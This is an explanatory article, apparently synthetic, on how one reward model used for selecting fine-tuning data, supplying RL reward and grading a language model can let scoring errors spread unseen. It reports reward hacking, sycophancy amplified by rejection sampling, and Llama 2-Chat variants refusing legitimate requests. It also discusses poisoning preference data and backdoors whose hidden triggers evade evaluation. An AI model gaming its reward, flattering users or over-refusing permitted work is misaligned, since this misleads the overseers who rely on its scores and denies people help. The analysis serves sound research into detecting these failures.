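# Using one reward model to train, filter and evaluate a language model

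## What a reward model is and the three jobs it can hold

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how good a person would find the answer. Chatbot developers use reward models in a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can look at two replies and pick the better one. Developers train the reward model on a limited number of these choices, and it can then score any answer, including answers no person has read. They use the scores to adjust a generative model, which is called the policy.

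A team can use a reward model's scores to select example answers for fine-tuning, to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, and to grade the finished policy. If one model does all three jobs, an error in its scores affects every stage.

### Training on pairs of answers

Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, describes the usual design: a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single score. Developers mostly fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write $r_a$ and $r_b$ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers the first is then

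$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

and training lowers the loss $-\log P$ over all the pairs, with the answer the annotator chose in the place of $a$.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The next training update would then push the scores towards the right order nearly three times as strongly.

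The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same result. A single score therefore means little by itself. Comparing scores for different prompts also means little, because every training pair contains two answers to the same prompt and the loss never compares scores across prompts.

The loss doesn't account for why annotators prefer an answer. Suppose they compare answers of equal quality, one of which ends in a bulleted summary, and pick the bulleted one 73% of the time. The loss is then lowest when the bulleted answer scores about 1.0 higher, so the bullets alone add about a point. An attacker could produce the same result by slipping enough pairs into the data in which the bulleted answer wins.

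Researchers usually check a new reward model by measuring its clean accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred on test pairs free of tampering. High accuracy does not guarantee that a reward model will work well in training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports training experiments in which a top benchmark score did not ensure a good policy, and results could fall significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

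### Selecting answers to train on

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a policy to reproduce example answers. People can write the examples, but rejection sampling gets them from the policy itself. As Lambert describes it, the team picks a set of prompts, samples N answers to each from the current policy, scores them all with the reward model and fine-tunes on the highest-scoring answers. Fine-tuning doesn't use the scores themselves and treats the selected answers just like examples written by people.

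In Lambert's worked example, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the team keeps only the first. A team can also pool the answers to all its prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. With his five prompts and twenty answers, the pooled top five include two answers to one prompt and none to another, so the reward model also determines which prompts the policy is trained on. Pooling requires comparing scores across prompts, but Bradley-Terry training does not calibrate them for this.

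Best-of-N sampling follows the same routine but doesn't fine-tune the policy. The system generates N answers and shows the user the one the reward model scores highest.

Rejection sampling can change a model's alignment as well as control the quality of its outputs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested rejection sampling with an off-the-shelf reward model on language models that already had various kinds of bad behaviour. The procedure could suppress some of these, but it systematically amplified sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The paper recommends auditing rejection sampling as a step that changes alignment.

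### Supplying the reward in PPO

Reinforcement learning uses the scores more directly. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a second network predicts the expected score for that prompt. In the same step, the algorithm updates the policy's weights to make the answer more likely if it scored above the prediction and less likely if it scored below it, with a limit on the size of each update. The slightly changed policy then generates new answers for the reward model to score.

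Many recent experiments replace PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant that needs less computation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *MedAD-R1* that GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer's score with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. The reward model plays the same role in both methods.

Left alone, either algorithm would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The full objective is

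$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] \; - \; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The KL term is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes an answer than the reference did. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become twenty times as likely to give a certain answer, that answer contributes a cost of 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. The bullets in the example above were worth a full point, so they would still pay. The penalty measures distance only: a move towards better answers costs as much as an equally long move towards a quirk of the reward model.

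Training requires a lot of scoring. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a policy against a judge, in their case a language model with a written marking scheme. Each step used 64 prompts with 32 answers each, which required 2,048 calls to the judge, and these calls took up most of the running time.

### Grading the finished policy

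In the last job, the reward model scores the trained policy's answers to a set of test prompts. The result is an average score, or the share of prompts on which the new version beats the old one. This scoring doesn't change any weights, but people use the result to decide which saved version to keep, whether a new method worked and whether to release the language model.

Cost is the main reason to also use the reward model for evaluation, since it is already running for the other two jobs. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at around $500,000, with delivery taking about six weeks and much of the early data unusable. That price is for training comparisons, but human evaluation needs the same kind of labour, and a training run can produce many versions of the language model to evaluate.

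Scoring for training and scoring for evaluation are also the same task. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics both take a generated text and estimate what people would think of it. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric, on a benchmark meant for reward models. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. Some developers design a reward model for several uses from the start. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a single "foundation" reward model that was used both to rank answers and to train policies.

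Gehrmann nevertheless argues that, although the two fields should share methods, reward models and evaluation metrics cannot replace each other. His reason is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a later author, according to Lambert.

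Training a policy on a reward model's score can make the score a worse measure of quality. For example, the longer answers that annotators compared may have been better on average because they contained more information. A score that rises with length would then predict quality fairly well. But a policy trained on that score produces longer answers without adding information, so the score no longer tracks quality.

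Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this decay in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model in place of human labelers and treated its score, called the gold score, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained a second reward model on the first one's labels, optimized against the second model with best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold score changed. Optimizing the imperfect second model's score too far can lower the gold score, an effect known as over-optimization.

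### Planted and accidental biases

A reward model is biased when it rewards a feature more than that feature adds to quality. Most known biases are unintended. Gehrmann's survey lists biases toward confident-sounding answers, long answers and style over content. Lambert adds prefix bias, where the opening words of an answer have too much influence on which answer is preferred. Biases toward length or formatting are easier to deal with because a developer can count words or bullet points. Sycophancy is harder because it reflects something in the annotators that the labelling instructions may not cover.

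In poisoning, an attacker deliberately corrupts some of the training data so that the resulting model learns a behaviour the attacker wants, such as giving a high score to any answer that recommends a certain product.

A bias's effect on test results depends less on its origin than on when it acts. An always-on bias affects ordinary prompts, so its feature appears in ordinary answers, and someone who thought to count it could find it. A backdoor acts only when the prompt contains its trigger, a particular word or pattern. On a test set without the trigger, clean accuracy and every answer can look normal.

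### New prompts and new judges

Researchers often defend an evaluation by calling it held-out. The term covers two different precautions, testing on prompts that were not in the policy's training data and grading with a judge that was not used in training.

Evaluating on new prompts guards against overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on others. Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimization, in which the policy has learned to score well even on new prompts, but the score itself is flawed. A policy that has learned to add bullet points will also add them to its responses to new prompts, and the same reward model will reward them again.

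Bhattarai and colleagues took the first precaution by setting aside 15% of their roughly 100,000 questions as a test set. The trained policy earned 71.7% of the available marks on these held-out questions, as scored by the same judge that had supplied the reward. This is good evidence that the policy generalized and that training produced the behavior the reward favored. It doesn't show whether the judge's marks were right, and a larger test set would not help because, as Bhattarai and colleagues point out, a judge's systematic errors do not average away. They also ran four reasoning benchmarks that did not use the judge, and the policy beat the original model on all of them. Those results are a real outside check, though on reasoning problems rather than on the kind of answer the judge was marking.

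Best-of-N involves a subtler reuse when the same scores both pick the winning answer and grade it. If a judge's scores vary from call to call, the winner is chosen partly by luck, and its score overstates its quality. With sixteen equally good answers and normally distributed noise, the overstatement averages about 1.8 standard deviations of the noise. Shah and Li (2026) prove in *Holdout Best-of-N* that using separate draws to pick the winner and to grade it removes this error. The resulting grade is an unbiased estimate of the judge's average opinion, which may still differ from what people think.

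Testing the reward model itself requires a different judge. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, only for evaluation, to keep its scores separate from the training reward. How many errors such a judge can reveal depends on how much it differs from the reward model. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split one preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half, one for training the policy and one for testing it. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's score stopped carrying over to the second's. This exposed errors specific to one half of the data, but it would miss a preference shared by all the annotators, because both halves would contain it.

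Separately built reward models can also share biases. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of image editing, found that a model trained on one reward model's choices also scored well with other public reward models, and suggests shared biases as the reason. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used different model families for the policy, the evaluator behind the reward and the final judge, but still warns that the judge's own stylistic preferences remain. An independent evaluator is therefore one that took no part in selection or training and does not share the reward model's data or biases. The second condition is much harder to establish. Even the best judge will miss a backdoor until someone gives the policy a prompt containing the trigger.

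Together, these points suggest how a bias could persist when one reward model holds all three jobs. The bias enters through the preference data, whether or not someone planted it. Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning then strengthen it in the policy, and the final evaluation misses it, either because the same model that rewarded the bias also assigns the grade or because the test prompts never trigger it. Each step is plausible, but any of them could fail. For example, the KL penalty may limit how far the policy shifts, or the bias may be too weak to change many selections. Researchers have mostly measured these steps one or two at a time, in language models, machine translation and image generation. No known experiment has poisoned a single reward model and tracked the effects through all three jobs.

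## One scoring error followed through selection, training and evaluation

In this invented example, 2% of a policy's answers contain a made-up quotation from an expert. Annotators who couldn't check the quotations liked them, so the reward model adds 1.5 points to any answer that has one. The fabrication lowers the answer's true quality by 0.5 points, which the reward model also subtracts, so an answer with a quotation scores 1.0 point higher than the same answer without it.

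The feature's starting share is p (2%), its bonus in the score is b (1.5), the loss in true quality it causes is c (0.5), and its net advantage is s = b − c (1.0). Answers also differ in small ways that are unrelated to quotations and that the reward model scores correctly.

### Selection makes a rare feature common

The team samples 32 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. A quotation outweighs every other difference, so the winner contains one whenever at least one of the 32 answers does. The share of winners with a quotation is

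$$1 - (1 - p)^N = 1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 0.48$$

The share of selected answers with made-up quotations would be 8% with N = 4 and 73% with N = 64. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected answers faithfully, 48% of the policy's answers now contain made-up quotations.

This is an upper limit, since best-of-N cannot pick an answer with a quotation if none of the samples contains one, and if the advantage were smaller, some answers with quotations would lose to better ones. If the other differences in score were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, equal to the quotation's advantage, about 10% of the winners would contain a quotation, which is still five times the starting share.

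An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. Only 4% of random pairs of answers from the original policy differ in whether they have a quotation, so a reward model with no other faults would still pick the truly better answer in 96% of pairs. On pairs from the fine-tuned policy, the same reward model would be right only half the time, because the answers it scores have changed.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive the same expression in a more general setting in *Whether or Where?*. They prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the average true quality of best-of-N picks by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the full range of quality. Such a defect has little effect on that average until N approaches 1/δ, which is 50 for the quotations.

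Selection also moves the policy away from where it started, and KL divergence measures how far. For best-of-N the distance is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

or about 2.5 nats for N = 32 (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). The formula is exact when no two answers tie and an upper bound when some do. A cruder bound, log N, has a short proof, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use. Drawing N answers and picking one at random reproduces the original policy. Always picking a particular one of the N, instead of a random one, adds at most log N. Raising the quotations from 2% to 48% accounts for at least 1.2 of the 2.5 nats.

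### Training multiplies the odds again

The KL-penalized objective for reinforcement learning has a known solution. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a survey for statisticians:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take two answers that are alike except for the quotation. The one with the quotation scores s higher, so training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(s/β). Because the other differences are independent of the quotations, the same factor applies to the odds of quotations overall.

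With β = 0.5 the factor is e², or about 7.4. A policy that starts with quotations in 2% of its answers has odds of about 1 to 49, and at the optimum 13% of its answers contain them. A policy that starts at 48% ends at 87%.

The higher figure assumes that the team penalizes movement away from the fine-tuned policy, which is the usual choice. The 48% then incurs no penalty, and only further movement does. If the team penalized movement away from the original policy instead, the optimum would be 13% regardless of selection, although a run that stopped early could end well above that.

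The choice of anchor also affects the KL the team sees on the training dashboard. Moving from 48% to 87% adds only 0.34 nats, whereas the KL at 87% is 3.0 nats when measured from the original 2%.

### Three judges grade the same policy

The share of answers with quotations has now risen from 2% to 87%, or by 0.85. The shared reward model gives each such answer a net point, so the average score it assigns rises by s × 0.85, or 0.85 points. True quality falls by c × 0.85, or 0.43 points. An independent evaluator without this bias would measure that loss.

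A judge might have half the bias, perhaps because its training data overlaps with the reward model's. It would add 0.75 points for a quotation and subtract 0.5, so its scores would show a gain of 0.21 points. A researcher could easily mistake this smaller gain for confirmation from a stricter judge. If a judge shares a fraction f of the bias, the measured change is (fb − c) times the rise, which is negative only if f is below c/b, or one third here. Machine translation researchers who select data with one metric and evaluate with a related one may have this problem.

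The error is even harder to see in win rates. Suppose a judge compares one answer from the new policy with one from the original on each prompt, and each policy wins half of the pairs that don't differ in quotations. The new policy wins 93% of the time under the shared reward model. It wins just as often under the judge with half the bias, because a win rate depends only on which answer scores higher. Under the independent evaluator, it wins only 7% of the time.

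When the reward model that selects a best-of-N answer also evaluates it, the expected win rate depends only on the number of candidates. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), a paper on inference-time alignment, cites the result that the selected answer beats a fresh one with probability n/(n + 1) under the reward that selected it. This is because each of the n + 1 answers, the n candidates and the fresh one, is equally likely to have the top score. With 32 candidates the win rate is 97%, and it would be 97% even if the scores were random numbers.

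### Sharing one job, two jobs or all three

The comparison of arrangements assumes that an independent evaluator, whose score equals true quality, does every job that the biased reward model doesn't do. It also assumes that fine-tuning copies the selected answers perfectly. N stays at 32 and β at 0.5.

| Jobs the biased reward model holds | Final share with quotations | Change in the evaluation score | Change in true quality |
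|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 25% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Training | near 0% | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Evaluation | near 0% | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Selection and training | 87% | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Selection and evaluation | 25% | +0.23 | −0.12 |
| Training and evaluation | near 0% | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| All three | 87% | +0.85 | −0.43 |

When the biased model is used only for selection, training with the independent reward counteracts its bias. Each quotation lowers the reward by half a point, so the odds shrink by a factor of e and the share falls from 48% to 25%. The team also gets an early warning, because the fine-tuned policy scores below the original on the independent reward before reinforcement learning begins. If the biased model also supplies the reward, the fine-tuned policy scores very well and the team gets no early warning. The problem shows up only in the final evaluation, after the team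 has paid for the whole training run.

If a team uses the biased model for selection and evaluation but not for training, the bad final grade disappears instead. But if the team logs both scores during reinforcement learning, it will still see the independent reward rise while the biased score falls.

An independent selector does surprisingly well in this example because it picks an answer with a quotation only if all 32 answers have one. The fine-tuned policy therefore produces almost no quotations for a biased reward to amplify. This result depends heavily on the policy copying the selected answers perfectly. If fine-tuning left quotations in 0.1% of answers, training with β = 0.5 would raise them to 0.7%, but β = 0.1 would raise them to 96%. If the evaluator were biased as well, the policy would still get a good final grade. The remaining clue would be that the policy's answers contain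 quotations while its fine-tuning examples contain none.

A biased reward model used only for evaluation doesn't change the policy's weights, and its score is off by a few hundredths of a point. The bias becomes dangerous when people use that score to choose among many saved versions of the policy, because this adds another round of selection based on the biased score.

When one reward model does all three jobs, there is no second score to compare with its own. The fine-tuned policy scores well, the reward rises throughout training and the final grade is high too. This fits the definition in *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), where a system is evaluation-blind to a failure if its measurements look the same as they would in a healthy system and no other signal flags the problem. Bajaj separates incidental blindness, where a known check would have caught the failure but nobody ran it, from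 structural blindness, where no use of the available signals could have revealed it.

The quotations are an incidental case because someone could count them. A backdoor with an unknown trigger is closer to a structural case. The paper is a taxonomy by one independent researcher, and it presents no new experiments on reward hacking.

### Proxy and gold scores since 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first released in 2022, took its gold scores from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The proxies' errors came from their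 limited size and data, not from a bias planted on purpose.

Let d be the square root of the KL from the initial policy. Two simple curves described the gold score, with constants a and k fitted separately for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - k\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - k \log d)$$

Both curves rise, peak and then fall. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/2k, and the gain has fallen to zero at twice that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to N = 60,000.

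Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion one, yet its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. The KL penalty acted like stopping the run early and gave no better gold score at a given KL distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

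In the quotation example, true quality falls from the start because the example leaves out ordinary differences in quality. Including them produces the initial rise. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the original policy is trained directly, without selection, true quality is about 0.02 points above its starting level at both β = 1 and β = 0.5. At β = 0.25 it is 0.09 points below that level, although the reward model's score has risen by 0.67. Ordinary quality improves in proportion to 1/β, but the odds of a quotation grow exponentially in 1/β, so the harm from a rare flaw is small at first and later exceeds the gains.

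Random noise in the scores alone would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the noise is normally distributed and independent of quality, a higher score still means higher expected quality, though by less than the score suggests. They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Gui and colleagues extend this to other kinds of noise. With normal errors, best-of-N keeps improving as N grows. With Laplace errors, where large mistakes are more common, it levels off. If extreme errors are common enough, the selected answer eventually becomes no better than an average one. Even normal noise can make the selected answer worse than a random one when the errors are largest on bad answers. In one such simulation, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

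Declines on real data were less common than the 2022 curves might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, using published sets of 32 answers per prompt. They found few failures among the highest-scoring answers, and all the failures were in code generation. But a set of 32 includes an answer from the top 1% of scores for only about a quarter of prompts, so the test provides little evidence about rarer defects.

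Aouad and colleagues filled a different gap, the effect of the amount of preference data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, and selected from as many as 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. This confirms the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw and adds a limit that depends on the data. The limit rises very slowly: going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 11%. The exact shape is less certain than the slow growth, since plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The study used no human labels and trained no policies by reinforcement learning. Its labels also came from the gold model itself, with or without random noise, so it doesn't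 cover a systematic preference among annotators. More comparisons from people who like made-up quotations would only teach the reward model that preference more reliably.

### The link to adaptive data analysis

Liu, Shi and Sun liken reward optimization to adaptive data analysis and selective inference in statistics. In adaptive data analysis, someone uses a dataset to choose a hypothesis and then tests it on the same data. The result looks stronger than it is because chance patterns in the data influenced the choice. Selective inference is the study of how to draw valid conclusions after such a choice. In reward optimization, the policy changes in response to the reward model's estimates, so it produces answers that were rare or absent when the reward model was trained. Good accuracy on the old answers doesn't guarantee good accuracy on the new ones.

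The connection goes beyond analogy. Aouad and colleagues trace the square-root law to a 2016 analysis of selection bias by Russo and Zou. In their own version, answers from the original policy have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. For any positive number t, a policy at KL distance K can improve average quality by at most

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

and choosing the best t turns this into σ√(2K). For best-of-32, K is 2.5 and the bound is 2.2 standard deviations. The best of 32 normal draws actually averages about 2.1, so the bound is quite tight.

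The same inequality applies to the reward model's errors. If the errors on the original policy's answers are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ, optimization can inflate the average score by at most τ√(2K) above the true average. A team could use this bound to estimate how far to trust a shared score, as long as it measures K from the original policy. Using the 0.34 nats shown on the dashboard in the quotation example would make the bound far too low.

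When earlier results on a dataset have shaped an analysis, the standard remedy is to test on fresh data. After a reward model has scored outputs for selection and training, evaluation needs a fresh source of judgements, because the same reward model would repeat its systematic errors on new prompts.

### When an error does little or no harm

One condition for the quotations to spread is that some of the policy's answers already contain them. If p = 0, the selection formula gives zero for every N, and multiplying odds of zero still gives zero. A very low p is nearly as safe in a short run. If one answer in 10,000 contains the quotations, best-of-32 raises the share to only 0.3%. An attacker therefore needs a behaviour that the policy already shows sometimes, or a way to introduce one. The Best-of-Venom experiments on poisoned preferences measured how much tampering that takes.

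The bonus must also exceed the loss in quality from the quotation. If the reward model added 0.3 points for a quotation that lowered quality by 0.5, its scores would be wrong, but s would be negative. Selection and training would still remove quotations, though more slowly than they should.

With a strong KL penalty (β = 5), training raises the share of quotations from 2% to only 2.4%, but the penalty also blocks most useful improvement. A strong penalty anchored to the fine-tuned policy keeps the share still high, near the 48% that selection produced.

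Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some wrong scores are harmless and others speed up learning. They analyse policy gradient methods, such as PPO, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. When the outputs share no features, the gradient for each output equals its current probability multiplied by its reward minus the policy's average reward. Errors on improbable outputs therefore have little effect. Most errors that leave an output's reward below the average also have little effect, because the policy moves away from that output anyway.

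A scoring error can help training when it underrates a mediocre output. In one simulation, the best output earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely at the start, the policy concentrated on it and stalled. Wrongly scoring it −1 led the policy straight to the best output. Training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints at once gave similar results. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. In other runs, giving half the reward for each worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither design is always better.

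The rarity of quotations protects the policy only for a short time. If we treat all answers with a quotation as one output, the initial push towards them is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. After selection it is 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25, nearly thirteen times as strong. Shang and colleagues' guarantee for improbable outputs also weakens as training gets longer, because the starting probability it requires shrinks exponentially. A bias that is harmless in a short run on the original policy can become harmful after rejection sampling or in a longer run.

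This makes a reward model hard to judge in isolation. Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model not used in training. They also designed accuracy measures that ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. These measures usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but their correlation with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

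## Llama 2-Chat: reward models that chose data, trained the policy and picked versions

In 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. During development, reward models selected answers for fine-tuning, supplied the reward for PPO and ranked candidate versions. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes each step. Meta kept retraining its reward models on new human comparisons, whereas the one in the quotation example stayed fixed. There is no sign that anyone poisoned these models, so any claim about how a planted bias would have fared is an inference.

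### Five rounds of training

Meta began by fine-tuning the pretrained models on 27,540 examples from annotators. It then collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model and marked which was better and by how much.

Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. It also added a margin m to the Bradley-Terry loss:

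$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and σ is the function that turns a gap in scores into a probability. The margin was larger when the annotator had a stronger preference. On the smaller of two scales that Meta tested, it was 1 point for "significantly better" and zero for "negligibly better". This gives an attacker some extra leverage. If the annotators in the earlier bullet-point example also called every preference significant, the best-fitting gap would rise from 1.0 points to about 1.6 with the same number of pairs.

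Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4 it used only rejection sampling, in which the latest 70-billion-parameter model generated answers and the best available reward model scored them. Through V3, these answers came only from the preceding version, and some abilities got worse. V3, for example, had more trouble writing rhyming poems. Adding top answers from all earlier versions fixed this, though it may also have carried answers that an early reward model had scored highly into later training.

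The smaller Llama 2-Chat models were trained on answers selected from the 70-billion-parameter model. A small model could therefore pick up a feature it had never produced, as long as the large model sometimes produced it and the reward model scored it highly. This differs from the quotation example, where selection could not spread a feature that the policy never produced.

After V4, Meta ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model and then sampled again from the result. The reward came from the safety model if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of unsafe answers fell below it, so an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could still get its reward from the helpfulness model.

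The KL penalty was weak. Meta rescaled the rewards so that one point was roughly one standard deviation, and set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.005 for its two largest models. With these settings, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a feature that raised the reward by 0.05 points by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Meta's runs lasted only 200 to 400 iterations and presumably ended far from that optimum, so stopping early probably limited the policy more than the penalty did.

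In each round, Meta chose among candidate versions by how much their scores had improved under the latest reward models. This saved money and time. Human raters later evaluated only the major versions, so a candidate that the reward models scored poorly might never have reached them.

The safety reward model filtered another set of training data. Meta generated cautious answers by adding an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to risky prompts. It kept a cautious answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original answer, then fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat to give the remaining cautious answers without the instruction.

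Average reward scores can miss problems that affect few answers. Meta trained six variants of Llama 2-Chat with between 0% and 100% of its safety data and scored them with its own reward models. More safety data raised the safety scores and left the average helpfulness score unchanged. But when Touvron and colleagues used the variants, they noticed that those trained with more safety data were more cautious. A separate classifier confirmed that these variants refused legitimate requests more often. Such refusals made up about 0.05% of answers to ordinary helpfulness prompts, too few to noticeably affect the average. They were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that the team had written to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

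### Three comparisons with ChatGPT

Meta compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT using its own reward models, GPT-4 and human raters.

| Judge | Prompts | Treatment of ties | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 584 for helpfulness, 1,586 for safety | Numerical scores rarely tie | Above 50% on both measures after RLHF-V3 |
| GPT-4 | The same validation prompts | Left out of Meta's headline chart | Above 60% for the latest version |
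| Human raters | 1,917 single-turn, 2,256 multi-turn | Reported separately, 31.5% | 36% wins, 32.5% losses |

Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model may favour Llama 2-Chat, so they also used GPT-4 as a judge. It gave Llama 2-Chat a smaller lead on the same prompts, which is some evidence that the reward models overrated Llama 2-Chat, although GPT-4 has biases of its own.

The difference between Llama 2-Chat's 36% win rate with human raters and its 60% win rate with GPT-4 as the judge does not measure either judge's bias. The human raters could answer "about the same", and did so for almost a third of the comparisons. Without those ties, Llama 2-Chat won 53% of comparisons (36 out of every 68.5). A reward model gives each response a score, so one response usually wins even when the gap is tiny.

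The remaining difference could come from the prompts. More than half of the human evaluation used conversations with several turns, and none of its prompts tested coding or reasoning. The raters also judged helpfulness, safety and honesty in a single question, while Meta's reward models scored helpfulness and safety separately.

A small change to the prompt shifted the human evaluation results considerably. In the main comparison, Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT received the same opening instruction to be helpful, safe and honest. When Meta removed it for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%.

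### How a planted bias could pass Meta's checks

To test whether the reward models tracked human judgement, Meta had three annotators rate a set of answers on a seven-point scale. The average reward rose with the ratings for both helpfulness and safety. This suggests that the rewards measured something people cared about, but the test is weak at detecting a rare bias. If 2% of the answers contained a made-up quotation that raised their reward by 1.5 points, the average reward would shift by only 0.03 points. The test would be better at exposing a bias towards a common feature, if the annotators didn't share the bias and someone compared answers with and without the feature.

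Citing Goodhart's law, Touvron and colleagues also trained a more general reward model on various public datasets. They saw no divergence between its scores and those of their main reward models, and suggest that the repeated retraining may have helped prevent it.

Suppose a hostile annotator at one of Meta's vendors had consistently favoured answers that recommended a certain product. The public datasets would not contain that preference. As the policy learned to recommend the product, Meta's main score would rise faster than the score from the reward model trained on public data, and the team could notice the gap. But Meta had also mixed public comparisons into the training data for its main reward models, so poisoned examples in a public dataset could have affected all of the reward models. A common human preference, such as a liking for long answers, could have done the same.

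Meta collected fresh comparisons to keep its reward models accurate as the policy changed. This was probably also the best protection against a bias that annotators disliked. If an unwanted feature became more common in the policy's responses, annotators would mark it down more often, and the next reward model would learn to penalize it. The first batch made up only 0.4% of the final comparisons, so later labels could outweigh poisoned labels that entered early. However, an attacker who stayed on the annotation team could keep adding poisoned labels, and if honest annotators liked the feature, they would reinforce it every week.

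Human evaluation of the major versions gives another chance to notice an always-on bias. But if 1% of answers recommended the product, the recommendation would appear for only about 42 of the 4,173 prompts in the ChatGPT comparison. The work was spread across many raters, so each case might just look like a slightly odd answer. The raters could also prefer the same kinds of answers the reward model scores highly. On some factual questions where both systems were correct, they preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style. Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards in the separate safety evaluation probably favoured their own models.

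None of these checks would reliably find a backdoor, because neither the annotators' prompts nor the test prompts were likely to contain its secret trigger. New labels also wouldn't correct the behaviour that the trigger sets off.

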